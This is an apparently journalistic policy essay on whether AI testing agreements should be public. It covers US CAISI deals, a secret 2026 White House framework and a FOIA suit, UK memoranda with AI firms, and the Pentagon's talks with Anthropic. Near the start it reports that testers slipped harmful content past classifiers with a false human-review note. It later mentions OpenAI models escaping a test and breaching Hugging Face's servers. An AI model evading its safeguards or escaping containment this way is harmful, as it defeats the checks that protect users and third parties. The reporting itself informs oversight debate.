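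On the same day, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described tests of its classifiers, filters meant to catch attempts to misuse a model. Government testers found they could get harmful material past the filters by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed it. They also developed a way to disguise harmful conversations that worked so broadly that Anthropic redesigned the system instead of patching the flaw.

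These accounts are informative, and OpenAI's includes a success rate that it could easily have left out. But Anthropic's post describes or promises a fix for every weakness it mentions, and neither company mentioned a finding it had disputed or ignored, or said whether a test had ever delayed a release. Anthropic also credited its findings to government testers in general, so readers cannot tell which came from the Americans and which from the British.

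CAISI could have filled these gaps but chose not to, or was not allowed to. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) appeared 13 days later and is three paragraphs long. It confirms that the companies made "concrete security improvements" as a result of CAISI's work, but it doesn't say what the improvements were and refers readers to the two blog posts, as UK AISI also did. The confirmation is some evidence that the companies' accounts were accurate, because a government agency would be reluctant to endorse an account it knew to be false, but it is not evidence that they were complete.

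CAISI disclosed much more about a company with which it had no such agreement. On September 30, five days after its note on OpenAI and Anthropic, it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek under a headline about their "shortcomings and risks". Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so CAISI did not need the company's permission to test them or publish the results. CAISI may have disclosed less about the American developers because a clause gives them control over publication, out of courtesy to partners, or because of a policy of promoting American AI. Each explanation would call for a different remedy, and the text of the agreements would probably show whether the first is correct.

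In June 2026 officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to pause publication of its reports while the government carried out that month's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. Testing would continue internally. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official the same month, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November, according to ABC News, the centre was informally reporting to a White House office and was still not publishing.

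The pause covered Chinese models too, so the confidentiality of the agreements cannot fully explain it. Publishing the agreements would not have lifted the pause. But if a public agreement had committed CAISI to release a summary of each test, the officials would have had to break that commitment openly or renegotiate it with five companies in order to pause.

The pause has made the companies' own documents harder to interpret. In July 2026 Transformer compared the safety documents OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 with those Anthropic published for Mythos and a related model, Fable. Both companies' documents listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. Perhaps CAISI found nothing, or perhaps it tested only what the models could do and left the British institute to test the safeguards. It may also have found problems that the companies could not or did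 not want to disclose. Readers could rule out some of these possibilities if they knew the agreements' terms on publication.

### Whether secrecy made the access possible

Developers can turn CAISI down, and what they have given government testers so far is sensitive. Anthropic gave them versions of its models without safeguards, details of how its protections work, a record of known vulnerabilities and live scores from its classifiers. OpenAI gave the British testers prototypes of its safeguards and switched off the system that would normally have banned them for their behaviour. Neither company is likely to have done this without a firm promise of confidentiality.

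In the dispute over who should do the testing, the Commerce Department's side warned that moving it to the intelligence agencies would drive companies away from voluntary cooperation, according to The Next Web. Companies might also leave if their agreements were published, but the warning is weak evidence of that, because a company could strongly object to testing by intelligence agencies without minding whether the public reads its agreement.

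The companies need a promise of confidentiality for the material they hand over. They have already described the kinds of access they gave in some detail on their own websites, so publishing a clause that requires a developer to supply a model without safeguards would tell competitors almost nothing new. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in those posts that it would have refused to sign if the terms had been public. OpenAI wrote that outside analysis of its systems "builds accountability and trust", and Anthropic encouraged other developers to work with the testers and share their lessons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, which announced the company's agreements with CAISI and UK AISI on May 5, made a similar point about trust. These statements are weak evidence that the companies would accept publication, because a company that preferred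 secrecy would be unlikely to say so in a blog post.

A better argument for secrecy is that the terms may differ between companies. Suppose one developer gives CAISI two months with each model and another gives it two weeks. If both agreements became public, CAISI could press the second developer to match the first, but the first could just as easily ask for the shorter period. CAISI has reason to fear this because it cannot compel anyone. It might also amend its agreements less readily if every amendment made the news. Nobody has been able to observe either effect so far, because no American testing agreement has been public long enough, if at all.

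In 2026, though, the known pressure for less disclosure came from officials, not developers. Officials had the announcement deleted, and they paused the reports a week after OpenAI called for a stronger CAISI. The White House was also keeping its August testing framework unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The companies may have privately asked for some of this, but the reporting on the deletion and the pause attributes both decisions to disagreements within the administration and to security concerns.

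## The White House testing framework of August 2026

In August 2026 the White House finished another arrangement, separate from the CAISI agreements, for testing AI models before their release. It has not published the text. A nonprofit sued for a copy, and at the end of October the government told the group that every page was exempt from FOIA.

### What Trump ordered in June

The framework comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack, set a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for the developers of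 such models.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a new model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days and work with them to choose "trusted partners", who receive the model before everyone else. This early access is partly meant to protect critical infrastructure. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank fix its systems or help a criminal break into them, so it makes sense to give the bank a head start.

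The 30 days end when the trusted partners receive the model, not when the public does. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have the model before the public does, so its public release could be delayed by much more than a month.

Under Trump's order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to enforce rights against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model for 40 days. Only the tests, not the framework, had to be classified. Trump also asked for confidentiality protections for the models that companies handed over.

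### What the framework reportedly contains

The agencies met their deadline. On August 3, Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials had invited Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies to review it the next day, according to PYMNTS's *White House Will Present Finalized AI Oversight Framework to Tech Giants Tuesday* (2026).

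Much of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people briefed on White House meetings who spoke to Axios. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the nonprofit's lawsuit, summarises their accounts. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently does not define these terms clearly. During the 30 days, a covered model would stay in a high-security environment, with a log of everyone who used it and restricted access for the company's own employees. Officials from several parts of the administration would review it.

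The limit on employees is not in Trump's order. It could be a heavy burden for a company that wants to keep improving a model until launch, but it might also make the tests more meaningful, because a model that staff cannot alter is more likely to be the one customers use. Nobody can judge these effects from a secondhand summary that does not establish whether the restriction applies to all employees.

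Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported, in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, that open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. This weakens one argument for publication. The *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, signed by 28 groups, complained that secrecy put open-source developers at a disadvantage, but a developer whose models are exempt has no review to prepare for. The argument still applies to small companies with closed models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that open-source programmers seem to have no way of becoming trusted partners. If so, they would have to wait for tools that could help them fix their own software.

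### Questions that outsiders could not answer

In an October article for the legal publication Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking which models the framework covered, who had access to its text and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Publishing the framework might not fully show which models it covers, because the NSA's threshold is classified. There is a reasonable case for keeping it secret, since a developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But the director of the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warned that nobody outside the process has the expertise and access to catch mistakes. It proposed that federally funded independent research centres check the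 assessments, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Both changes would leave the tests secret.

*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on October 6 that two Democratic senators had written to officials about the industry's influence on the text. The coalition had already argued that legislators needed to see the framework because they were drafting rules on the same subject.

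The question about foreign governments matters most to Britain, whose AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests American models before release. US officials have reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let American agencies test new models before AISI does. It is unclear whether this request is part of the framework. Trump's order gives the US government its 30 days before a developer releases a model to "other trusted partners", so AISI already has to wait if it counts as one of those partners.

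American officials may well want to know what a powerful model can do before any foreign government does, even a friendly one. But much of the harm would fall on Britain, which was not a party to the arrangement. If AISI received a model a month later and the launch date stayed the same, its staff would have less time to find problems, or none. American users could be harmed too, because AISI found several of the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in mid-2026. A clause about who tests first contains no technical information, so any reason for hiding it from the British public would have to be diplomatic.

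### Whether the framework is a licensing system

Conner called the framework a "de facto" licensing system. A licensing system requires people to get permission before acting, lets officials refuse it, and penalises those who act without it.

On paper, joining the framework is voluntary, Trump's order does not authorise permits, and the framework's reported contents do not include a power to block a release.

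But developers had good reason to wonder what would happen if they refused. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The bureau relied on its power over exports, which no one had previously used to control access to an AI model, according to Protect Democracy. At first, Anthropic could restore Mythos 5 only for trusted partners chosen by government agencies. The bureau lifted the controls on June 30. Around the same time, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its new models to partners vetted by officials.

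A developer deciding in August whether to join the voluntary framework knew that the government had recently used export controls to force a competitor's best models off the market in an hour and a half. The order's clause against licensing would not have prevented this, because it limits only what officials can do under one section of the order, and export control is a separate power.

Conner's label fits the choice of early customers better than it fits the public release of a model. The government has since acknowledged sending AI labs 28 emails and letters that identified the trusted partners it had cleared to use a covered model before release. Clearing customers is quite similar to granting licences, although officials may simply have approved whichever names the companies proposed. The nonprofit Protect Democracy goes further, asserting on its page about the case, *Uncovering the Trump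 administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release their products. The Anthropic order supports that claim for a few weeks in June, but there seems to be no public evidence that officials have used the framework itself to stop a release.

Publishing the text would help settle whether the framework is a licensing scheme. Readers could see what happens if testers find something alarming on the 29th day, and whether a company that declines to take part faces any consequence. If the framework contains neither a veto nor a penalty, the administration would benefit from publishing it, because the text would be its best answer to the charge of secret licensing.

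### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests on August 7 to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the framework's text and legal authority, and the names of the companies involved. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse the government launched in July under the same order to work with AI companies on finding and fixing software flaws.

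The agencies were slow to answer the request. The cyber director's office replied on August 17 that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office asked for the request to be sent another way. The Treasury and the bureau did not acknowledge it within the ten days that agencies have to decide whether a request deserves priority.

Protect Democracy sued in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., on September 1 and asked for an order requiring the agencies to respond by the end of the month. To win the order, it had to show that the records would lose much of their value if they came late. GOLD EAGLE depends on a law that shields companies when they share information about cyber threats. That law was due to expire on September 30, and Congress was deciding whether to renew it. California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards without having seen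 the federal ones. Companies were also releasing new models every few weeks or months, and each model might be reviewed under rules that the public could not examine.

Protect Democracy also cited a July incident in which OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report on what went wrong, and two independent research groups had published their own analysis. The nonprofit pointed out that these researchers could not know whether the government's review tested for the same kind of failure. This is probably its best argument that secrecy could make AI less safe as well as less accountable.

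By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, all from the science office, which had blacked out nearly everything on them. Marcus could learn little from them except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

On September 15 the two sides filed a joint report with the court, in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the documents naming the trusted partners, the terms companies had received for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the records showing the legal authority for both programmes. The Information described the September deal as one the government later failed to honour. But an agency can agree to look for a record and still claim the record is exempt, so the deal may never have included a promise to release anything.

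The cyber director's office answered on October 30 on behalf of all four agencies. It found 30 records totaling 60 pages and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The office also supplied an index describing each record, which shows that the framework is a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another seven pages are a draft of the executive order from May 24, and the remaining 46 are the 28 messages to AI labs about trusted partners.

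The index contains no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. The only record the government offered on legal authority is the May draft, which officials wrote before either programme existed. Perhaps nobody wrote a separate legal analysis, or the search missed it. The messages start on June 25, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were apparently clearing partners before they had settled the rules.

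By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's refusal to release the framework, and none seems to have followed by early December. The framework was still secret then, four months after its completion.

### The government's reasons for secrecy

Officials initially said very little about why they were keeping the framework private. In August an unnamed White House official told Axios that materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". This remark asserts that the government need not publish the framework but gives no reason for keeping it private.

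By October the cyber director's office was claiming that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and it invoked Exemption 1, which covers only classified information. The two positions are hard to reconcile. Someone may have classified the framework after August, or the official may have been wrong. Or only part of the document may be classified, but then the office should have been able to release the rest, and it claimed that nothing could be separated out. A judge might also ask how officials could show the text to company representatives, since seeing classified material normally requires a security clearance.

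The office also relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which Congress was deciding whether to renew. The act protects information that companies share about cyber threats, so it is hard to see how it applies to rules the government wrote itself.

The framework is a finished document that officials showed to outsiders, so it is hard to describe as an internal deliberation under Exemption 5. The office's claim of presidential communications privilege, under the same exemption, may be stronger because that privilege can cover final documents, but sharing the text with companies would probably weaken this claim too. Withholding the draft order is a much more ordinary use of the exemption.

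The government has a better case for withholding the names of trusted partners. It argues under Exemption 4 that the names come from confidential customer lists that the labs submitted, and companies do usually guard such lists. Hackers might also target a hospital or utility if they knew it had early access to a powerful model. But the messages record which partners the government approved, and that was the government's own decision. The Federal Reserve lost a similar argument over its emergency loans. That ruling does not bind the court in Washington, however, which could decide that releasing the approved names would reveal too much of the customer lists.

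Even if the government is right about the names and the threshold, its reasons do not obviously apply to the basic procedure, such as who conducts the review, how a developer can challenge a decision and what happens when the 30 days run out. Axios had published several procedural details by August 4, and in Bot Mutiny's account of the October refusal, the government does not identify any harm from their publication.

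### CAISI staff and the White House

Some important arrangements may not be written down, possibly including CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report from November, describes concerns about what this reporting means for the centre's independence.

Testers who answer to political staff could be pressured to go easy on a company the president likes, or to be harsh with one he doesn't. The administration has been in open conflict with some developers, so the worry is plausible. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a test result, though, and the White House has an ordinary need to know what CAISI finds. Trump's order had already given CAISI's parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role in designing the classified tests and the framework.

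Publishing the CAISI agreements would not reveal an informal request of this kind. Publication could still help if the agreements listed who may receive test results, because a company or journalist could then check whether the White House office was on the list.

### The September accord and its deadlines

The White House was much more open about the September accord with six developers. Trump posted the text, so the accord appears to be public in full. Outsiders cannot be certain that the post contained everything the companies signed, but there seem to have been no reports of an annex or side letter.

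The text set out four commitments without dates, as Stan reported in December, so nobody could show that a company was late. The White House supplied the dates on December 3, after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met with the companies. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the company names a team, though it could relabel existing staff |
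| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Whether the company names the auditor, but not what the auditor will examine |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | Whether the roadmap exists, and later whether the company keeps to it |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Very little, unless the company publishes the standards |
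| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the company reports a meeting, though it promised only to aim for one |

The roadmap is probably the most useful commitment for outsiders, because a company has to announce it and it should contain further dates. Journalists can also compare the six companies, because they all have the same deadlines. If five name an auditor by New Year and one does not, the sixth will have to explain why.

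The accord also shows that publicity does not always drive companies away. Six large developers signed a text that Trump published within hours, and they later accepted public dates. But this was an easy case, because the promises were broad, a company executive had drafted them, and signing in public brought good publicity. The framework asks developers for more, including access to unreleased models, and they might reasonably want more privacy for that.

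Even so, the companies' wishes cannot explain everything that the White House has withheld. The accord mainly contains company promises, while the framework governs what officials may do with the companies' models and who uses them first. A published framework with dates would let outsiders check the government as they can now check the six signatories. For each covered model, they could ask when officials received it, when the 30 days ended and when the first trusted partner got access.

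## Britain's published memoranda with AI companies

The British government posts some of its agreements with AI developers on its website. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published the first, *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), in February 2025. It later published memoranda with OpenAI (2025), Google DeepMind (2025) and the Canadian developer Cohere (2025) under almost the same title. Each takes about five minutes to read.

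The published memoranda mainly concern the use of AI in government and the wider economy, and each has a short passage on Britain's testing body, AISI. They are not testing agreements like the unpublished American memoranda.

### What the four texts contain

| Subject | Anthropic, February 2025 | Cohere, June 2025 | OpenAI, July 2025 | Google DeepMind, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security research | Continued research with AISI on capabilities and risks | Possible research with AISI | Possible new programme for sharing technical information | "Priority technical access" for AISI to frontier models, and joint research |
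| Public services | Better online access to government information | AI tools for civil servants, and work on AI in defence | Possible uses in justice, defence, security and education | A possible Gemini offer for departments, and a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum |
| Infrastructure | Securing the supply chain for advanced AI | Nothing | Possible role in AI Growth Zones, areas meant for data centres | Automated laboratories |
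| Data | Use of Anthropic's figures on how people use its models | No terms on sharing data | No terms on sharing data | No personal data without a separate agreement |
| Duration | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

All four memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding. The first three cover later purchases in one sentence. In the Anthropic and OpenAI versions, that sentence states, rather confusingly, that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". The Google DeepMind memorandum is much clearer. It states that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for government work, and it commits nobody to spending money.

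But under the same memorandum, Google may lend engineers to government departments and will explore selling them a package of its products. A company that has already worked inside a department is likely to know more than its rivals about what the department needs, so it may have an advantage in a later competition even if all bidders are treated equally.

The agreement lasts 36 months from the last signature, but the published copy gives no signature dates, so readers can only estimate when it ends.

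On June 8, 2026, DSIT published two more memoranda, one with ElevenLabs (2026), which makes AI voices, and one with Synthesia (2026), which makes AI videos. The Synthesia memorandum is about training workers to use AI and does not mention AISI. Its signature is dated June 2025, which is presumably a typing error.

Because the OpenAI memorandum was published, readers could check the government's announcement against it. The UK government's press release, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, said that OpenAI would share more technical information with AISI. In the memorandum, the two sides agreed only that their work "may include" a programme for sharing it. The headline announced a bigger London office, which the memorandum does not mention. The press release linked to the memorandum and repeated that it was not binding, so the government was not hiding the difference.

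Publication also helped outsiders judge what happened next. Valliance, a consultancy that sells AI services, used a freedom of information request to ask about trials under the OpenAI memorandum. DSIT replied that it had run none, according to UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026), published more than seven months after the signing. Valliance could have asked this even if the government had only announced the memorandum, but outsiders needed the text to tell that OpenAI and DSIT had never promised a trial.

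### AISI's access to unreleased models

AISI has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and changing that would take legislation, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Its access depends on what the companies have agreed to. None of the published memoranda sets out those terms, including how much notice AISI gets, whether it receives models without safeguards, and whether a company can stop it from publishing its findings.

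Google DeepMind's promise of "priority technical access" comes closest to a commitment to testing before release, but "priority" could mean before the public, before other governments or merely before other researchers. The memorandum also promises British scientists "priority access" to the company's scientific tools, where the word has no obvious connection to such testing.

Google DeepMind signed a second memorandum with AISI, on research. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes it as covering joint publications and shared access to data and ideas. The first two topics are the effect of AI on the economy and the monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. AISI does not seem to have published the memorandum itself, so the public has the full text of the general agreement but only a summary of the one that probably governs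 the daily work. Even the research memorandum may not contain the terms of access for model testing, because AISI described that testing as existing work that the new partnership builds on.

Ministers have also declined to say which models AISI has seen. In January 2026, the government was asked in Parliament whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before their release, as it had received Google's Gemini 3. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He added that AISI aims to publish results where it can.

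The government was more forthcoming that September, after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Mythos 5.1 model before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch a week earlier. The January question also concerned models already on the market, so it is hard to see why naming models was too sensitive then but not in September, unless OpenAI had given its permission.

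Outsiders could not tell whether Anthropic had broken an agreement. Its published memorandum promises continued research with AISI, which could go on while Anthropic withheld a particular model, but Anthropic may have promised AISI access in another agreement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access to Mythos 5.1 and had not publicly explained why it treated AISI differently.

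Later that month, news emerged that the White House had asked to test new models before AISI did. British access resumed after 17 days, following lobbying by Narayan. When reporters asked whether this would last, Narayan said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). Neither government appears to have published the terms on which access resumed.

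Publishing the terms would not have given AISI the power to require access to models. After the Mythos report, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argued that an institute that relies on companies volunteering "has no teeth", and called for governments to make testing mandatory. But a public promise of access would have made it harder for Anthropic to withhold a model without giving a reason.

There is also a diplomatic case for keeping these terms private, though ministers usually give a commercial reason first. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. If so, a company that had publicly promised to show Britain its models before release might have attracted American pressure sooner. AISI may prefer an arrangement that companies can restore quietly.

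### Vague promises and dependence on a few companies

Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called the OpenAI memorandum "very thin on detail" and asked what public data the company could use for training. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government's OpenAI deal* noted that the text included no way to measure success. According to the BBC's *OpenAI and UK sign deal to use AI in public services*, the campaign group Foxglove called the memorandum "hopelessly vague" and warned that public data would be very valuable to OpenAI.

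DSIT replied that the partnership "does not give OpenAI access to government datasets" and that any purchase would follow the usual process. The memorandum grants no access to data, but it does not rule it out. DSIT's reply did not address the complaint about measuring success.

In *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, Kirkwood (2025) objected more to the government's relationship with OpenAI than to the wording of the memorandum. Kirkwood argued that informal deals let large American firms put their products into public services before any competitive tender, which makes it difficult for the government to switch suppliers or regulate them. A government source had told The Guardian that a separate Google Cloud deal did not go out to tender because no money was changing hands. Kirkwood also expected OpenAI's advice to favour British start-ups that build on its products.

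None of the memoranda is exclusive, and Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* pointed out that the government could still accept a rival offer from Anthropic. But a department can become dependent on one company through many small decisions, each of them formally open to competition. The BBC reported that the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had dined with Sam Altman in March and April 2025, which it learned from the government's published records of ministers' meetings, not from the memorandum with OpenAI.

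The Google DeepMind memorandum, published five months after the OpenAI one, has the clause on personal data and the much fuller clause on procurement. DSIT may have added them in response to the criticism, in which case publication improved the next agreement. But nobody seems to have shown that the criticism led to the changes, and Google's lawyers may just have been more careful.

The memoranda are weak evidence that writing for the public makes an agreement vague. Engadget attributed the OpenAI memorandum's noncommittal tone to its being non-binding, which is probably the main reason. DSIT published all of these memoranda and none is binding, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of publication from the effect of being non-binding. But published memoranda can be more specific than OpenAI's. The Google DeepMind memorandum names particular products and a duration, and the ElevenLabs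 one names two planned studies, including one on whether people can recognise AI-generated voices.

A bigger risk may be that the parties publish general promises and put the details elsewhere. The chipmaker NVIDIA and DSIT did this openly in their memorandum on AI and advanced connectivity (2025), which leaves "resource commitments and timelines" to later agreements. Google DeepMind's two memoranda may follow the same pattern. Comparing them would test this fairly well, because they have nearly the same parties and only one was written for publication.

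### The Information Commissioner and Amazon

Anyone can request the research memorandum under Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 43 of the act protects the commercial interests of any person, including the public authority itself, so officials can withhold a clause that they wrote themselves. Exemption 4 of the American Freedom of Information Act does not allow this. But section 43 is a qualified exemption, so officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure, which Exemption 4 does not require.

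A request about Amazon shows how the British test can work. In September 2024 somebody asked DSIT for records of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment by its cloud computing business. DSIT's *Response* (2024) included agendas, notes of two meetings and some emails. The agenda for September 3 included, among subjects prepared in case they came up, investigations by the competition regulator and legislation on frontier AI safety. The public would not have learned from any memorandum that the same meeting might cover a company's investment and the laws that would apply to it.

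DSIT withheld the rest, including officials' briefings. Besides section 43, it relied on section 36, which allows information to be withheld if a designated person reasonably believes that disclosure would inhibit frank advice or discussion. It argued that new ministers needed a "safe space" and that companies would be less candid about their plans if their remarks became public.

The requester's complaint apparently led to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) decision *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), issued on December 5, 2025, more than 14 months after the original request. The Commissioner, who rules on such disputes, accepted both exemptions and ordered nothing further. A similar complaint failed in the ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026), although the Treasury had missed the legal deadline for replying and released more material during the investigation.

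These rulings protect the discussions behind a deal but do not settle whether the government can withhold a signed agreement. An older case about the health department's contract with Amazon is a better guide to that question. Privacy International, a campaign group, asked for the contract in October 2019 and received a redacted copy. The Commissioner read the full version and ordered the release of one clause in April 2021, finding that the commercial exemption did not cover it. Privacy International's *Challenge to Big Tech commercial interests in healthcare* reports that the Commissioner let the department withhold the other provisions because they were largely commercial and would not help the public understand the sharing of personal data.

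By that reasoning, a clause on how long AISI has to test a model should have a good chance of release, since it would help the public understand the testing. DSIT could also cite national security or relations with other countries to withhold the clause. It used both exemptions to withhold parts of its records of other technology meetings in its *Response* (June 2025).

In the same reply, DSIT warned that disclosure could make companies reluctant to negotiate with it, yet it published the Cohere memorandum 11 days later. At least seven companies have signed memoranda that DSIT then published, though these companies, like the signatories of the September accord, gave up little by signing.

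Requesters also need to know what to ask for. The culture department refused a request for all its memoranda, contracts and other agreements with a list of companies because answering would have cost too much, according to DCMS's *FOI2025/08916* (2025). People can ask for Google DeepMind's research memorandum on its own only because AISI announced that it exists.

### Experiments on openness and trust

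Onwurah said that more openness about the OpenAI deal was important for public trust. DSIT's reply about Amazon also listed greater trust among the reasons for disclosure. Researchers have tested whether openness increases trust by showing people different amounts of information about a government decision and asking what they think of the people who made it, with mixed results.

In *Transparency of Public Decision-Making*, Grimmelikhuijsen (2010) studied how people reacted to the minutes of a Dutch local council. People who saw more information rated the council as less competent than people who saw none. Those who received only a restricted version thought the council less honest. The second result suggests that readers may take a redacted record as a sign that someone has something to hide.

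*The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu, Hong and colleagues, 2013) reports similar experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea. Transparency had a small and sometimes negative effect on trust in both countries, and the negative effect was much stronger in South Korea. The researchers suggested that cultural attitudes to authority might explain the difference, but comparing two countries cannot establish that.

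Other experiments have found benefits from openness. De Fine Licht, Naurin, Esaiasson and colleagues (2014), in *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, had people read short accounts of representatives making decisions in schools. Openness could make people more willing to accept the procedure, even when the representatives decided in private and carefully justified the decision afterwards. Full openness did better than this only when the discussion came close to a democratic ideal, with people listening to each other and giving reasons.

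The effect of openness may also depend on the subject of the decision. In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) found that openness tended to help decision-makers less on questions of human life and well-being than on matters such as culture and leisure. AI testing is arguably closer to the first group, since officials may have to weigh the risk of a serious accident or attack against the benefits of a new product.

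None of these experiments involved an AI company or a signed agreement. Participants mostly read a short text once and answered questions soon afterwards, so the results show little about how years of published or secret agreements affect trust. Participants also had to read the text, whereas most of the public will never open a memorandum and will hear about it from journalists and campaigners.

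The school experiments support DSIT's habit of keeping its discussions private and publishing the result. But they also suggest that the reasons matter, and DSIT gave few. In its press release on OpenAI, it praised the partnership at length without explaining why it had chosen that company or what it would count as success.

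## The Pentagon's talks with Anthropic and OpenAI in early 2026

The companies that signed Britain's memoranda promised very little. In early 2026, the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI were negotiating over the much harder question of whether the US armed forces could use their models to watch Americans or to run weapons without human control. Anthropic took its argument to the public before it had a deal, while OpenAI signed first and then published part of the text.

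### How the talks with Anthropic broke down

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform, and officials told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin issued the order in August after Anthropic sued.

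From December to early March, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei argued that AI had made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons. Michael replied that the proposed limits were "just not workable", according to court documents reported in The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026).

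The public heard about the dispute in pieces. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, while anonymous sources described the talks to reporters. In February, *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) revealed that Amodei had outraged Michael in December with his answer to a hypothetical question about whether the military could use Claude to stop missiles flying towards the United States. The two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of the conversation (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic*, 2026), and outsiders had no way to tell which was right.

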